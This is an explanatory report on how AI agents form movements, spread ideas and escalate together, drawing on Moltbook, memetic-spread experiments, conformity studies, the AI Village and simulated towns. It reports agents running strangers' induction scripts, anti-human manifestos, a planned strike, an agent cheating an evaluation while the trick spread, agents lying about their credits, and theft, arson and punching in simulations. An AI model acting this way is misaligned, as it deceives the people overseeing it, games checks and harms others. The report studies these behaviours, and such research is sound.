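This religion reached beyond the forum. Platformer reports that the agent that created it also built its website. Hybrid Horizons' *When the Parrots Built Their Own Church* describes agents inviting others to run a shell script, a file of computer commands, that would formally induct them. Running the script counts as follow-through, because the agent used a tool on its owner's machine in response to a story it had read. The act was small, but a stranger's script can contain any command. There is no sign that converts changed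 how they did their ordinary work, for instance by resting on a Sabbath.

Memeothy's owner says the religion took shape "while I slept". Alexander doubts this and suspects human guidance or a standing prompt to keep working on the religion. Li's timing data show that the founder posted irregularly. None of this settles how much the owner shaped the religion, because an owner can write a devout persona before going to bed and truthfully say that the religion formed overnight.

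TokhyAgent promoted the religion Emergence in hundreds of messages asking other agents to join, and some of its texts offered guidance on reaching full consciousness. Believers treated Claude 3 Opus, an older Anthropic model, as an ancestral hero. After three days, Alexander estimated that each religion had tens or even hundreds of followers, but he reports nothing that Emergence's adherents did elsewhere. He also groups it with the mystical beliefs about awakening that chatbots had already been producing in private conversations with people. Agents trained on similar text could arrive at such a faith without TokhyAgent, so Emergence's following is poor evidence that TokhyAgent converted other agents.

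### Manifestos

An agent named "evil" posted a manifesto titled "TOTAL PURGE", which called for the deletion of human influence and drew 2,966 comments. Such posts were rare. Zhang and colleagues classified 646 posts, or 0.47% of the total, as anti-human and 13,644 as pro-human.

Vote counts made calls to awaken or break free look more popular than they were. Zhang and colleagues counted 27,269 agents on the site in the nine days they studied, but the four highest-scoring posts from that period had between 585,000 and 731,000 points each. Three of the four were such calls. Another agent had meanwhile published working code for exploiting a flaw in the voting system. In the larger collection behind *Form Without Function*, which runs to 9 March, the top post has 7,858 upvotes.

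The three calls to awaken came from accounts named SlimeZone, EnronEnjoyer and MilkMan. The same names appear in Li's study among four accounts that wrote 32% of all comments up to 5 February, nearly all of them on 5 February itself. When two or more of the four commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li concludes that one person ran all four, though their text varies enough that there may have been several operators. Either way, the most visible calls for liberation on Moltbook probably came from somebody's scripts.

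Other agents discussed this material more often than they went along with it. Zhang and colleagues classed 17% of the responses to attack posts, a category that includes these calls, as philosophical engagement, 7.5% as defensive and 4.9% as compliant, meaning that the reply went along with the post. The data don't show any agent later acting against its owner, but public posts could hardly show that.

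### The strike of 1 March

ClaudeAlliance's planned strike had attracted only two recruits, DialecticalBot and DialecticClawd. Alexander said that even a small strike would move him towards calling Moltbook real.

There appears to be no report that the strike took place. *Form Without Function* covers the planned date and finds that posting fell by 48% around 1 March, but it attributes the fall to a complete redesign of the heartbeat checklist at about that time. The fall would not be evidence of a strike anyway, because the plan was for striking agents to switch models and go on posting as usual. To detect the strike, someone would need the three owners' logs or their bills from the model companies. It most likely never happened, but with three participants it could have happened without anybody noticing.

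There is a clearer case of agents following through for money than out of solidarity. One agent offered a dollar in cryptocurrency to others that would review its owner's product and post about it. A few accepted, and Alexander thinks at least one finished the task and got paid, possibly without human help.

### Many posts, little conversation

Movements need members who respond to one another, and several research teams have measured how much agents do this. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) asked whether taking part changes what an agent writes, beyond any drift it would have shown anyway. They turned each post into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. The average embedding for each day soon settled and barely changed afterwards, while individual posts stayed quite different from one another. They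 report "profound inertia" in individual agents, which ignored community feedback and did not react to those they interacted with. They suggest that an agent's direction most likely comes from its model or its first prompt.

*Attraction, Not Adaptation* (2026), which covers Moltbook's first 100 days, attributes the distinct language of the site's communities to agents gathering where others already write as they do. *The Moltbook Files* (2026), however, cites research in which agents shifted their content towards whatever earned upvotes.

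Lai and colleagues also seem to disagree with the inertia study by Li, Li and Zhou, which found no trend toward sameness. They followed individual agents over several weeks, in data running to mid-June, and found that each agent's posts became more alike. On their scale, identical texts score 0 and unrelated Reddit posts about 0.89. A Moltbook agent's posts within one week averaged 0.49 apart, compared with 0.79 for a Reddit user, and the agents' average fell by about 0.013 a week over their first four weeks. Agents also grew more like their nearest peers, but only slightly. Both findings can be true, because a platform can stay varied overall while each agent on it becomes more repetitive, and Li, Li and Zhou studied the first weeks, when many new agents were still joining. The narrowing doesn't prove that agents influence each other either, since an agent that keeps rereading its own notes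 might become more repetitive without any contact with others.

The figures on conversation vary more. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) has the longest series, with 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments by 184,909 active agents from 27 January to 6 October. In the table, reciprocity is the share of links from one agent to another that the second agent returned.

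| Study | Period | Depth of discussion | Reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li | 14 days | 93.8% of comments answer the post itself | 1.09% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 9 days | 88.8% of comments answer the post itself; no chain deeper than 4 | 4.1% |
| *Form Without Function* | 40 days | 85.6% of threads have no replies to comments; deepest chain 47 | 3.3% |
| De Marzo and colleagues | 8 months | Of threads with 25 or more comments, 13.2% have no replies to comments; median depth 3 | not reported |

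Zhang and colleagues saw no chain deeper than four replies in nine days, but the site had no rule setting that limit. *Form Without Function* covered a longer period and revisited 7,243 busy posts to collect nested comments that its first pass had missed. Both differences help explain why it found a chain of 47. Such chains were still rare, as only 0.5% of threads reached a depth of three.

The 85.6% and 13.2% figures differ because the two studies measured different threads. *Form Without Function* counted every thread with at least one comment, and a thread with one comment cannot branch. De Marzo and colleagues measured depth only in larger discussions. Even those grew mainly because more agents answered the original post, with few longer exchanges.

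Estimates of reciprocity depend more on the measure than on the period. Li counted only comments on another agent's posts. Zhang and colleagues also counted replies to comments, which give an author more chances to reply in turn, and got a figure nearly four times as high from roughly the same days. All three figures are far below the 20% to 60% that these studies quote for people, although the 22% for Twitter describes mutual following, which takes less effort than a reply. The platform's newness probably doesn't fully explain the gap, because *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026), with data up to 31 July, still reports weaker reciprocity on Moltbook than on Reddit.

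*Form Without Function* gives further evidence that agents took up little of what others wrote. It reports that 91.4% of agents that posted never commented in their own threads. The median first comment arrived within 55 seconds. An automated classifier found no argumentative link (support, conflict or rephrasing) between 64.6% of comments and the posts they answered.

De Marzo and colleagues instead stress the resemblance to human networks. A few posts attract enormous discussions while most attract almost none, and interest fades at a similar rate, with a ten-hour-old post gaining comments about a tenth as fast as a one-hour-old post. This doesn't conflict with the other results, because a feed that shows everyone the newest and highest-ranked posts can produce such patterns even if no agent remembers any other. The one difference that held up under the researchers' checks was that upvotes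 grew more slowly than comments as discussions got larger, whereas on Reddit the two rise together.

### Did the projects die because agents could not sustain them?

Alexander attributed the abandoned religions and start-ups to the models' short time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a person would need to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. Claude Opus 4.5, then a leading model, had a horizon of about four hours on programming tasks. In four hours, a person can invent a religion and write its manifesto but can't build a following. Alexander expected Moltbook to become more real as horizons lengthened, and noted that they were doubling every five months. At that rate, a four-hour horizon in early February would grow to about twelve hours by early October.

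Later agents can carry out demanding work together, as about 700 of OpenAI's did when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, but activity on Moltbook did not show a corresponding change. Its weekly active population peaked near 124,000 agents during the launch and then fell more than tenfold, and the number of submolts receiving posts each week fell by a similar factor. De Marzo and colleagues also compared posts created on the 15th of each month from February to August, following each for 30 days. The distribution of discussion lifetimes was similar in every group, and most discussions ended within hours. If short horizons had been the main obstacle, the August discussions should have lasted longer than the February ones.

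This test is imperfect because outsiders don't know which models the remaining agents run on, and some owners may never have upgraded. A project can also continue after the thread that announced it ends. Still, two other explanations fit the record better than time horizons do.

One possible reason the agents dropped these stories is that their owners lost interest. By early March, 92.7% of the agents with at least five actions had gone silent, and a religion can't continue once the agents promoting it are switched off. The other is that the agents' checklist had no step for returning to anything they had started. *Form Without Function* found that agents ignored general advice in Moltbook's files, such as encouragement to upvote good posts, until it became an explicit step. Hard limits introduced on 8 February, by contrast, cut the average newcomer's first-day actions from 33 to 4 overnight.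 An agent that reads a new feed and a new list of tasks every half hour has little reason to resume a revolution from the previous week unless a file includes a reminder.

The strike illustrates the difference, because it required very little organising. Each agent needed a dated line in its heartbeat file and permission to change its model setting. Even a newer model would have needed that line, and an older one could have followed it. Alexander asked how agents with a four-hour horizon could organise something a month ahead, but he partly concedes the point when he guesses that the longest-lived projects lasted because of human guidance, unusual software or a stable prompt.

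### The Agent Village

In June 2026 at the "Agent Village" in California, 239 agents serving human residents produced 147 accepted introductions and drafted a charter.

An accepted introduction has an effect outside the conversation, because someone agreed to it and may now meet a person they would otherwise have missed. Moltbook's religions produced few such effects, despite its far larger population. The village's agents had residents to serve and people who could accept their introductions, and either of those could explain the difference without any shared story. The total number of accepted introductions doesn't give a success rate, which would also require the number that people turned down. It also doesn't show coordinated action in the strict sense, since an agent could suggest a good match without adjusting to what other agents were doing. The charter is closer to Moltbook's manifestos.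 It would count as follow-through if agents later changed their behavior because of it, for example by declining an introduction that it forbade.

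## How do personas and ideas spread from one agent to another?

Agents on Moltbook mostly ignored what other agents wrote, so ideas rarely spread between them. In laboratory experiments, researchers have traced a single idea from the first message to the files of agents that had never interacted with the one that sent it. Other experiments measure how strongly agents follow a group. We need both kinds of experiment to tell whether agents agree because an idea spread between them or because they are copies of one model.

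### One idea, from message to memory

Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, set six agents to work on a shared coding project and gave one of them standing instructions to love whales deeply and spread that love. They had developed these instructions by having a language model write variants over several generations and keeping the ones that spread best. The experiment therefore shows what an optimised idea can do, but gives little evidence of how often ideas spread unaided.

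The process starts when an agent *posts* the idea. The whale agent, which could only send direct messages, asked its colleagues about their "last breach" and invited them to help save the voices of whales. This step fails if the agent can reach too few others. When the researchers let the first agent message only one colleague, who had to pass the idea to the rest, adoption was low.

Another agent then has to read the idea, which means software must put the text into that agent's context. On a forum, an agent sees only the posts its feed returns when it checks in, so a filter or a batch of newer posts can stop the idea before another model processes it.

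Next, an agent that reads the idea has to *repeat* it. One agent replied that it had been writing cipher functions mechanically and said it now saw that preservation mattered. Another, which had started without the idea, sent other agents a specification of sperm whale clicks. Idle agents with no task or identity were more susceptible, and a brief warning in an agent's instructions made it almost immune. Susceptibility also depended on the idea, as Claude Haiku 4.5 took up whale welfare but not "AI supremacy", the view that AI systems should dominate humans, while Gemini 3 Flash took up both.

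The idea will not outlast the session unless the agent saves it. At the end of each run, the researchers warned the agents that their context was about to disappear and gave them one more turn to write in MEMORY.md. They counted an agent as infected only if its file clearly advocated the idea. Developers can restrict what an agent saves. *SemaClaw* (2026) describes an agent whose SOUL.md is separate from its memory and stays fixed for the agent's lifetime. That protects the identity file, but the agent can still save an idea in another file. Claude Haiku 4.5 was often reluctant to overwrite SOUL.md, and the ideas that spread among Haiku agents contained instructions to create new files instead.

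Finally, the agent has to *act or post* under the idea's influence in a later session. Papadopoulos and colleagues tested this with a chain of agents that met in pairs and lost their context between sessions, so only files could carry the idea forward. Some ideas survived up to ten hops mostly intact, but others changed. A message about AI rights no longer mentioned rights but still included a "Chain of Minds", in which each agent promises to treat the next as real. A message about dependence on American technology became a note about dependence on Linux. The altered versions could spread just as well, so the last agent in a chain may not hold the first agent's belief.

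Missing tools can also prevent this last step. The whale enthusiasts wrote code to translate whale calls and planned to contact researchers, but they had no access to email.

### *Ikhlas* and lasting memory

Eudaemon_0 seems to have adopted *ikhlas*, or sincerity, on Moltbook through the same steps. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander suggests that giving prayer reminders had put the source, an agent called AI-Noon, into an Islamic frame of mind, at least until its context changed. Eudaemon_0 then mentioned the concept so often that Alexander called this monomania.

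Eudaemon_0 wrote that it had learned more about *ikhlas* in a private conversation with AI-Noon. Alexander guesses, also in Astral Codex Ten, that the two agents used Claude Connect, a messaging app made by Eudaemon_0's owner, and that the app can keep another agent's messages in the receiver's prompt permanently. This would explain why Eudaemon_0 adopted the idea and became obsessed with it. It would have read the word on every turn and had a reason to mention it whatever the topic, whereas it would have lost a word seen once in a feed when the session ended. Eudaemon_0's saved files could confirm the guess. They might also show that its owner, who had an app to promote, had encouraged the theme.

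*Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) reports a controlled experiment that swapped memories between an agent with an authoritarian persona and agents with personas from a collection called Nemotron. Agents that kept their own persona but received the other's memories scored between the two originals on a battery of personality tests, so changing the memories was enough to change behaviour. However, each persona had shaped the memories it accumulated, so the swap also carried over some of the donor's character.

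### Spiral personas and their human carriers

Ideas can also pass between models through people. For *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), Adele Lopez read hundreds or perhaps thousands of online accounts, mostly on Reddit, to find out what chatbots were doing with users who had apparently become psychotic. Lopez concluded that most cases did not involve psychosis. The cases had in common a type of chatbot character, which Lopez named the Spiral Persona because spirals were one of its main themes. These characters persuaded users to promote certain interests, including "awakening" more characters of the same kind.

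*Persona Parasitology*, a later essay, describes the personas as spreading between users and models through "seeds" and "spores". In the simplest case, one user posts text from a chatbot and another user pastes it into a different chatbot, which adopts the persona. Because users save and repost the text themselves, the chatbot needs neither tools nor a memory file, but the spread stops when they lose interest. The persona can return after the chat closes as long as the user has kept the text. Lopez thinks users pass the text on partly out of altruism and partly out of an inflated sense of their own importance, which the chatbot has encouraged.

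Lopez was looking for such cases, so the collection can't show how common they are. Similar personas may also have arisen separately, as may Emergence, Moltbook's version of this faith. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that talk of consciousness, resonance, mirrors and echoes kept appearing in their evolved messages, largely regardless of the idea being spread. If models already associate this style with spreading ideas, a seed may only trigger a persona that the second model was already prone to produce.

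### Two models of spread

We can estimate how far an idea will travel by counting how many new posts each post produces:

R = readers per post × chance that a reader adopts and reposts

If 50 agents read each post and 1% of them adopt and repost the idea, each post leads to an average of 0.5 new posts (R = 0.5). Each round is on average half the size of the last, and the whole chain averages two posts, including the original. At 3%, R is 1.5, and the tenth round averages about 58 posts. Growth then slows only when few new readers are left. Even at 3%, an idea that starts from a single post dies out by chance in the early rounds about 41% of the time.

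Papadopoulos and colleagues express the same condition in terms of contacts. If each meeting passes on the idea with probability p, the idea tends to grow when carriers meet more than 1/p agents. At 1%, a carrier needs more than 100 readers, and at 3% it needs at least 34. A defence can therefore work without making every agent immune. If each carrier has 50 readers, halving a 3% adoption rate would reduce R from 1.5 to 0.75, and the idea would die out.

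This model treats each reader's decision as independent, so it describes a strike poorly. An agent might refuse to strike alone but agree to join fifty others. The sociologist Mark Granovetter's threshold model describes such cases by giving each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will.

Suppose each of 100 agents will join a strike once a certain number of others have stopped work, and these thresholds run 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The agent with a threshold of 0 stops work on its own, the agent with a threshold of 1 joins it, then the agent with a threshold of 2, and so on until all 100 have joined. But if the agent with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first agent would still stop work and no one would join it.

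The two groups differ only slightly, in one member's willingness to strike. A failed strike is therefore weak evidence that the other agents were unwilling, and a large strike doesn't show that most of them were eager.

### How agents converge

Experiments on group decisions measure how much an agent's choice depends on what others have chosen. In the largest of these, reported in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024; published in Science Advances in 2026), agents chose between two meaningless options, such as the letters k and z. Half the agents began with each option. The software repeatedly picked an agent at random, showed it every other agent's current choice and asked which option it wanted to support. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds, no reward for agreeing and no instruction to follow the majority.

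The researchers describe the state of the group by m, the number of agents supporting the first option minus the number supporting the second, divided by the total. For nearly all the models they tested, the chance of choosing the first option closely followed

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1]

Here β, the "majority force", measures how strongly a model follows the majority. If 30 of 50 agents support k, m is 0.2. A model with β = 1 then chooses k about 60% of the time, which maintains the existing split. With β = 3 it chooses k about 77% of the time, so the majority tends to grow. Below β = 1, a majority tends to shrink, and the group agrees only by chance.

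Larger groups need a stronger majority force to reach agreement, roughly half the natural logarithm of the group's size, but for most models the force weakens as groups grow. The researchers estimated that agreement becomes impractical above about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still had more than enough majority force at 1,000, the largest size they examined. They timed only one full run with 1,000 agents, using GPT-4 Turbo. De Marzo says in ScienceAlert's *1000 AI agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to* that the results don't show that agents can already work together on complex tasks.

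Agreement is less reliable when agents have to negotiate it. In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026), agents exchanged messages to settle on a number, with no stake in which number won. Groups often failed to agree even without a saboteur, and larger groups did worse. Most failures were timeouts or stalled discussions. The agents choosing between k and z had an easier task, with only two options and a complete list of everyone's choices.

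Agents can also converge without seeing the whole group. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) repeatedly paired 24 agents at random and asked each to choose one of ten letters. Both agents gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent saw its last five games but did not know that it belonged to a larger population. With three of the four models, the whole group had settled on one letter by about round 15, and groups of 200 also reached agreement. In a two-letter version, Llama 3.1 agents kept their letter 99.4% of the time if their first game was a match and switched 97.3% of the time if it wasn't.

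Flint Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used a rival letter. The share of these agents needed to convert the rest depended on the model and on which letter the group had already adopted, ranging from 2% in one case with Llama 3 to 67% in one with Llama 2. Similar experiments with people support a threshold of about 25%, but these results give no reason to expect a single threshold for agents.

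### Conformity when some answers are better

In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch had people judge the lengths of lines after hearing others give the same wrong answer, and many went along with the group. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) adapted this test for six recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. The researchers asked each model to fill a blank in a sentence 100 times. They then gave it a choice of words, first without any other answers and then with answers from invented participants who all agreed.

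When the participants chose a less common answer that the model had already given on its own, its share rose by 22 percentage points with one participant and 49 with ten. With ten participants, a word the model had never given but that was close in meaning to its most common answer gained 30 points, while a word with a very different meaning gained nothing. Going from five participants to ten made little difference. In Granovetter's terms, agents seem to have low thresholds for ideas they already find plausible, but no number of peers in this test persuaded them to adopt a far-fetched one. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou suggest that a series of small, plausible steps could move a model more effectively.

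Who the peers are also matters. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) gave 12 models questions with one correct answer and showed them seven peers who all gave the same wrong answer. The study labelled some peers as members of the model's own group and others as outsiders. The table shows how often the models switched from their own answer to the peers' wrong one.

| Peers giving the wrong answer | Model answers immediately | Model reasons first |
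|---|---|---|
| No group labels | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| Model's own group | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| Another group | 7.6% | 5.6% |

Arbitrary names such as Group Blue and Group Green were enough to produce the effect. When a model's own group was wrong, the presence of one correct member of another group raised conformity to 21.4%. Members of an agent religion might therefore persuade one another more easily than outsiders could correct them. But the differences were fairly small, and most were no longer statistically significant when the models reasoned first.

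An agent made more stubborn so that it resists its peers' bad ideas may also ignore their good warnings. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) measures how often models keep a correct answer when their peers are wrong, and how often they accept a correction when their peers are right. Its main finding is a trade-off between the two.

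### Common origin or influence?

Copies of one model often agree without influencing one another. When Flint Ashery and colleagues let agents choose from the whole alphabet, populations consistently settled on A because individual agents preferred it before interacting. Someone who saw only the result could mistake that shared preference for a convention the agents had worked out together.

Testing the same model alone and with peers is one way to separate the two explanations. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou did this, and their models' answers changed when invented peers appeared, which common training can't explain. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) reports that interaction can amplify, create or even override individual biases. City St George's, a university in London, gives an example in which Llama agents had to agree on one of two words, "straight"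 or "gay". Individually they preferred "straight", but groups of six or more moved towards "gay".

Another test changes the starting majority while keeping the model and the question fixed. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) ran 50 copies of Gemma 3 27B on pairs of opinions. From an even split, the agents consistently came to favour gender self-identification over classification by biological sex. When 45 of the 50 started on the other side, nearly every run ended on that side. If the agents agreed only because they share a model, both starting points should have led to the same outcome. When the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, however, the agents always returned to renewables, the model's own preference.

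The researchers capture both forces by adding a bias, h, to the earlier formula:

P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

A large h pulls the group back to the model's preference, while a large β can keep it at the majority's current opinion. In one run on the gender question, the researchers added 35 agents that never changed their opinion and later removed them. The original 50 agents switched sides while the 35 were present and did not switch back after they were removed. No agent remembered the 35, but each still read a list of opinions that the 35 had helped to change. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues call this "collective misalignment", meaning a departure from the group's usual preference, whether or not it is harmful.

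Agents that post similar things may have influenced each other or may have chosen the same community, and researchers usually can't rerun events on a live platform with a different starting majority to find out. In *Artificial intelligence chatbots mimic human collective behaviour* (2024), communities formed around similar content in a simulated network of 33,299 chatbots, but this alone does not show that any chatbot changed another's views. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* cites a proof by Shalizi and Thomas that observational data generally cannot separate sorting into similar groups from contagion without further assumptions.

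*Attraction, Not Adaptation* followed the same agents over time and found that those active for at least ten weeks did not grow more alike, even in communities that became more uniform overall. Newcomers' first posts already had a similarity of 0.47 to the community they joined, compared with 0.34 to a random other community. Li and colleagues based their finding of inertia partly on a similar before-and-after comparison, in which agents that had commented on a post were as likely to move away from its content as towards it.

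A sudden burst of similar posts is also weak evidence that an idea spread from one agent to another, because many owners could have given their agents the same instructions. *MoltNet* recorded such a burst on 9 February, when 356,389 posts, 96% of that day's total, contained commands for a token called mbc-20.

The best evidence of influence would come from a study that traces an idea to one agent, records who read it, and includes a comparison group that never saw it. The *ikhlas* case has a likely source but no comparison group. A Google DeepMind experiment comes closer. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes 100 agents working on 71 open problems, with a shared library that displayed every successful submission. One agent found a way to cheat the evaluation system, and the trick spread through the library and later through direct messages. Some agents were reluctant at first but adopted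 it under competitive pressure. Running another 100 agents on the same problems without the library or the messages would show how many find the trick on their own.

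## When does a shared story escalate, and what stops it?

The whale enthusiasts in the *Mind Viruses* experiment mostly ended up with the same goals as the first whale agent. Other groups of agents have gone further than their members probably would have alone.

### How a group goes further than its members

Suppose a bakery runs three agents, one each for orders, invoices and deliveries, that share a message board. A café is late with a payment, and the orders agent suggests a friendly reminder. The invoices agent replies, "Good idea, and let's add a late fee." The deliveries agent writes, "Agreed, and I'll hold tomorrow's bread until they pay." The orders agent then offers to warn other suppliers about the café. If the owner had asked any one of them alone about a late payment, it would probably have sent just the reminder. In the group, each agent treated the latest proposal as the baseline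 and added a little to it.

Something like this happened in the AI Village. The project gives agents built on different companies' models their own computers, memory files, email and a group chat, and sets them goals lasting one to three weeks. Kozobarich, in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, describes the agents brainstorming uses for a tool that let them ask people to do physical tasks. Claude Opus 4 proposed an artwork visible from satellites, and Gemini 2.5 cut this down to a scavenger hunt. The agents then praised one another's suggestions and kept adding to them. Within five minutes the scavenger hunt included buried time capsules, environmental sensors, civic surveys and a schedule covering 24 time zones. The project failed because it had grown too large, so only the plans and documents escalated.

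Agents can also mistake agreement for evidence. In the bakery example, the deliveries agent asks whether the café really hasn't paid. The invoices agent replies that the orders agent says it hasn't, and the orders agent agrees. But the orders agent is only repeating what the invoices agent told it that morning. The deliveries agent counts two confirmations and holds the bread, although nobody has checked the bank account.

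The AI Village agents made a similar mistake while building a video game together. Each day every agent secretly rolled a virtual die, and any agent that rolled a one had to slip a reference to an egg into the code without the others noticing. The group could vote out anyone it suspected. DeepSeek saw uneven indentation in GPT-5's code, turned the spaces into a string of Es and Gs, and concluded that this was a hidden egg. Kozobarich found no egg or encoded pattern, but the group voted GPT-5 out. The suspicion led to more than talk, because a vote could bar an agent from working on the game.

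A *role* brings its own expectations. Suppose the bakery's owner has given the deliveries agent the title of credit guard. The café pays half of what it owes, and the orders agent proposes releasing the bread. "My job is to hold the line until they've paid everything," the guard answers. If its title had been scheduler, it might have sent the van. Guards in stories rarely let people through, and the model is now continuing a story with a guard in it. A role's influence has limits, though. Some saboteurs in the egg game gave themselves away in the chat, and others were so strongly trained to help that they could barely play a villain.

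*Public promises* make it harder to turn back. The orders agent has told the café, and posted on the board, that there will be no bread until the account is clear, "no exceptions". That evening the bank finds that the café paid on Monday under the wrong reference number. "We said no exceptions," the invoices agent writes. "If we back down now, they'll ignore us next time." An agent that had announced nothing could have corrected its records, but these three reread the promise whenever they check the board. The promise may also draw in agents that were willing to join once two or three others had.

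In the AI Village, the agents voted out Claude Code after it had a technical failure. The next day, an administrator explained that the failure was real. The agents acknowledged this but let their vote stand, and one later recorded that Claude Code had been "falsely claiming platform issues". Loyalty to a group can harm its members more than a wrong vote does, as with the pressure to make sacrifices among OpenAI's agents in July 2026.

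### Five towns with the same rules

The AI Village is not a controlled experiment, so it can't show how often groups escalate or why. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) compared five simulated towns that differed only in the models running their inhabitants. Each town had ten agents with names, jobs, diaries and lasting memories, and ran for up to 15 days. The agents could walk around, talk, publish, pay one another and pass laws with 70% of the vote. Their energy drained constantly, they had to spend credits to recharge it, and they died if it ran out.

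The rules banned theft, violence, arson and deception, but nobody enforced them, and the tools for punching, stealing and burning buildings worked. The simulation therefore recorded actions with consequences inside the town, as well as talk. The crime counts below come from *Emergence World*, a web page by Emergence AI, the company that built the towns.

| Model running the agents | Crimes | Survivors out of ten | What happened |
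|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 | Agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 | Crime was still rising at the end |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 | All agents died within about four days |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 | All agents died within seven days |
| Mixture of all four | 352 | 3 | Crime rose steeply, then levelled off |

Akkil and colleagues report 237 offences in the mixed town, counting punches, thefts and arson. The web page's count may also include intimidation. The company ran each configuration several times and reports that the broad outcomes repeated. However, it gives figures from only one run of each and does not claim that the models caused the differences.

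Deaths are a poor guide to violence in these towns, since the town with the most crime lost no agents and the GPT-5-mini town died out after only two crimes. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) examined the released logs and found that the agents appear to have died from lack of energy, not from crime. Grok's agents probably did not kill one another, although fighting may have distracted them from recharging. Retaliation does seem to have escalated in their town. *AI替主人社交一个月，当了147次红娘* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu, reports that one agent punched another at the start, the victim hit back at once, and thefts soon followed.

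The agents' instructions partly invited this. Every agent needed "Influence", and the prompt listed ways to restore it, including to "assert social dominance through physical interactions" such as punching and intimidation. The next sentence described physical violence as criminal. One agent, Anchor, had the title of conflict mediator and instructions to "manufacture productive conflict". The suggested methods included physical confrontation.

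Hyland-Wood and colleagues rebuilt a smaller version of the town and ran it repeatedly with a newer Grok model in all ten agents. In one of their studies, an agent called Anchor committed 827 of the 917 crimes. They had raised the rewards for crime to make sure there would be enough to study, so the total is weak evidence about the original town. The distribution is more informative because it shows that most of the disorder came from Anchor acting out its assigned role, and that the other nine agents joined in only to a limited extent.

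But Anchor had the same instructions in Claude's town, where nobody committed a crime. In the mixed town, where Gemini ran Anchor, it committed three of the 237 offences. Instructing an agent to engage in conflict evidently leads to violence only with some models. Akkil and colleagues found the same for Kade, the town's risk researcher, which broke the rules in 3.6% of its actions when Grok ran it and 0.07% when Claude did.

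Chance also has a large effect. Five of Hyland-Wood and colleagues' runs under the same rules produced 2, 13, 33, 89 and 123 crimes. Luck could therefore easily explain the gap between 183 crimes in Grok's town and 352 in the mixed town. It is much harder to attribute the difference between Claude's zero and Gemini's 683 to luck, especially as the company saw similar outcomes when it repeated the runs.

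The mixed town comes closest to testing whether an agent's neighbours change its behaviour. Akkil and colleagues argue that they do, and call the effect "normative drift". Grok's agents broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions in their own town but only 0.4% in the mixed one, so their neighbours may have restrained them. However, the mixed town had only three Grok agents, and none had Anchor's job.

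Claude's agents went from no offences to three in 8,168 actions. Emergence AI interprets this as peaceful agents learning coercion from their neighbours. Two of the three offences were thefts, and Huxiu reports that a Claude agent stole twice from a neighbour that had set fire to its home. Those thefts look more like revenge on one neighbour than adopting a new norm. A stronger test would place a single agent among scripted neighbours that never retaliate, then compare it with the same agent in a real group.

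The towns also show that agents' talk can greatly exceed their actions. Akkil and colleagues checked what agents said against the records of payments and votes. Grok's agents alone offered to buy votes about 25 times and offered five bribes, but across all five towns only two vote trades and no bribes were completed. Claude's agents, which committed no crimes, told the most confirmed lies. In 18 cases, one of them begged for credits and claimed to have none while its account still held some.

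### Were the agents following a script?

Critics of such simulations argue that researchers find group behaviour because they built it into the simulation. A prompt may tell agents how to behave, or the set-up may resemble a famous experiment so closely that the model reproduces the known result. If agents in a simulated town then turned violent, they might appear to be influencing one another when each was responding separately to the same instructions or familiar story.

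*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025; September 2026 version) examines this objection across 576 simulations from 350 papers. Six recent models read each simulation's instructions and correctly inferred its purpose in 65.2% of cases. They also judged that 50.6% of the prompts steered agents excessively towards the behaviour under study. Only 2.4% of the simulations met all six of the paper's standards, which include real interaction between agents and comparison of the results with data about people.

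The reviewers then reran five experiments with the suspected faults removed.

| Experiment | What the reviewers changed | Original result | Result of the rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news | Removed an instruction to show confirmation bias | 56% of agents believed the story | 33% believed it |
| Friends and enemies | Made agents infer relationships from conversation | 60.7% of groups of three followed the expected pattern | 34.4% followed it |
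| Telephone game | Removed an instruction to be as accurate as possible | Messages kept much of their meaning | Meaning drifted faster |
| Following the herd | Replaced stated vote counts with a discussion | Agents switched towards the majority | They switched less, and in some settings not at all |
| Growth of a social network | Hid how many friends each agent had | A few agents gained many friends | The same pattern appeared |

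All five experiments concern what agents said, believed or chose, and none involved actions comparable to arson or theft. They weaken the original findings to different degrees. A third of the agents still believed the fake news without any instruction to be biased, and the network result held up. The clearest sign of a script came from the friends-and-enemies experiment, which tests psychologist Fritz Heider's theory. The theory predicts, for example, that the enemy of an enemy becomes a friend. In the original version, agents often cited it in their reasoning when deciding whom to like. In the rerun, an agent with two friends who hated each other typically noticed the tension and kept both friendships.

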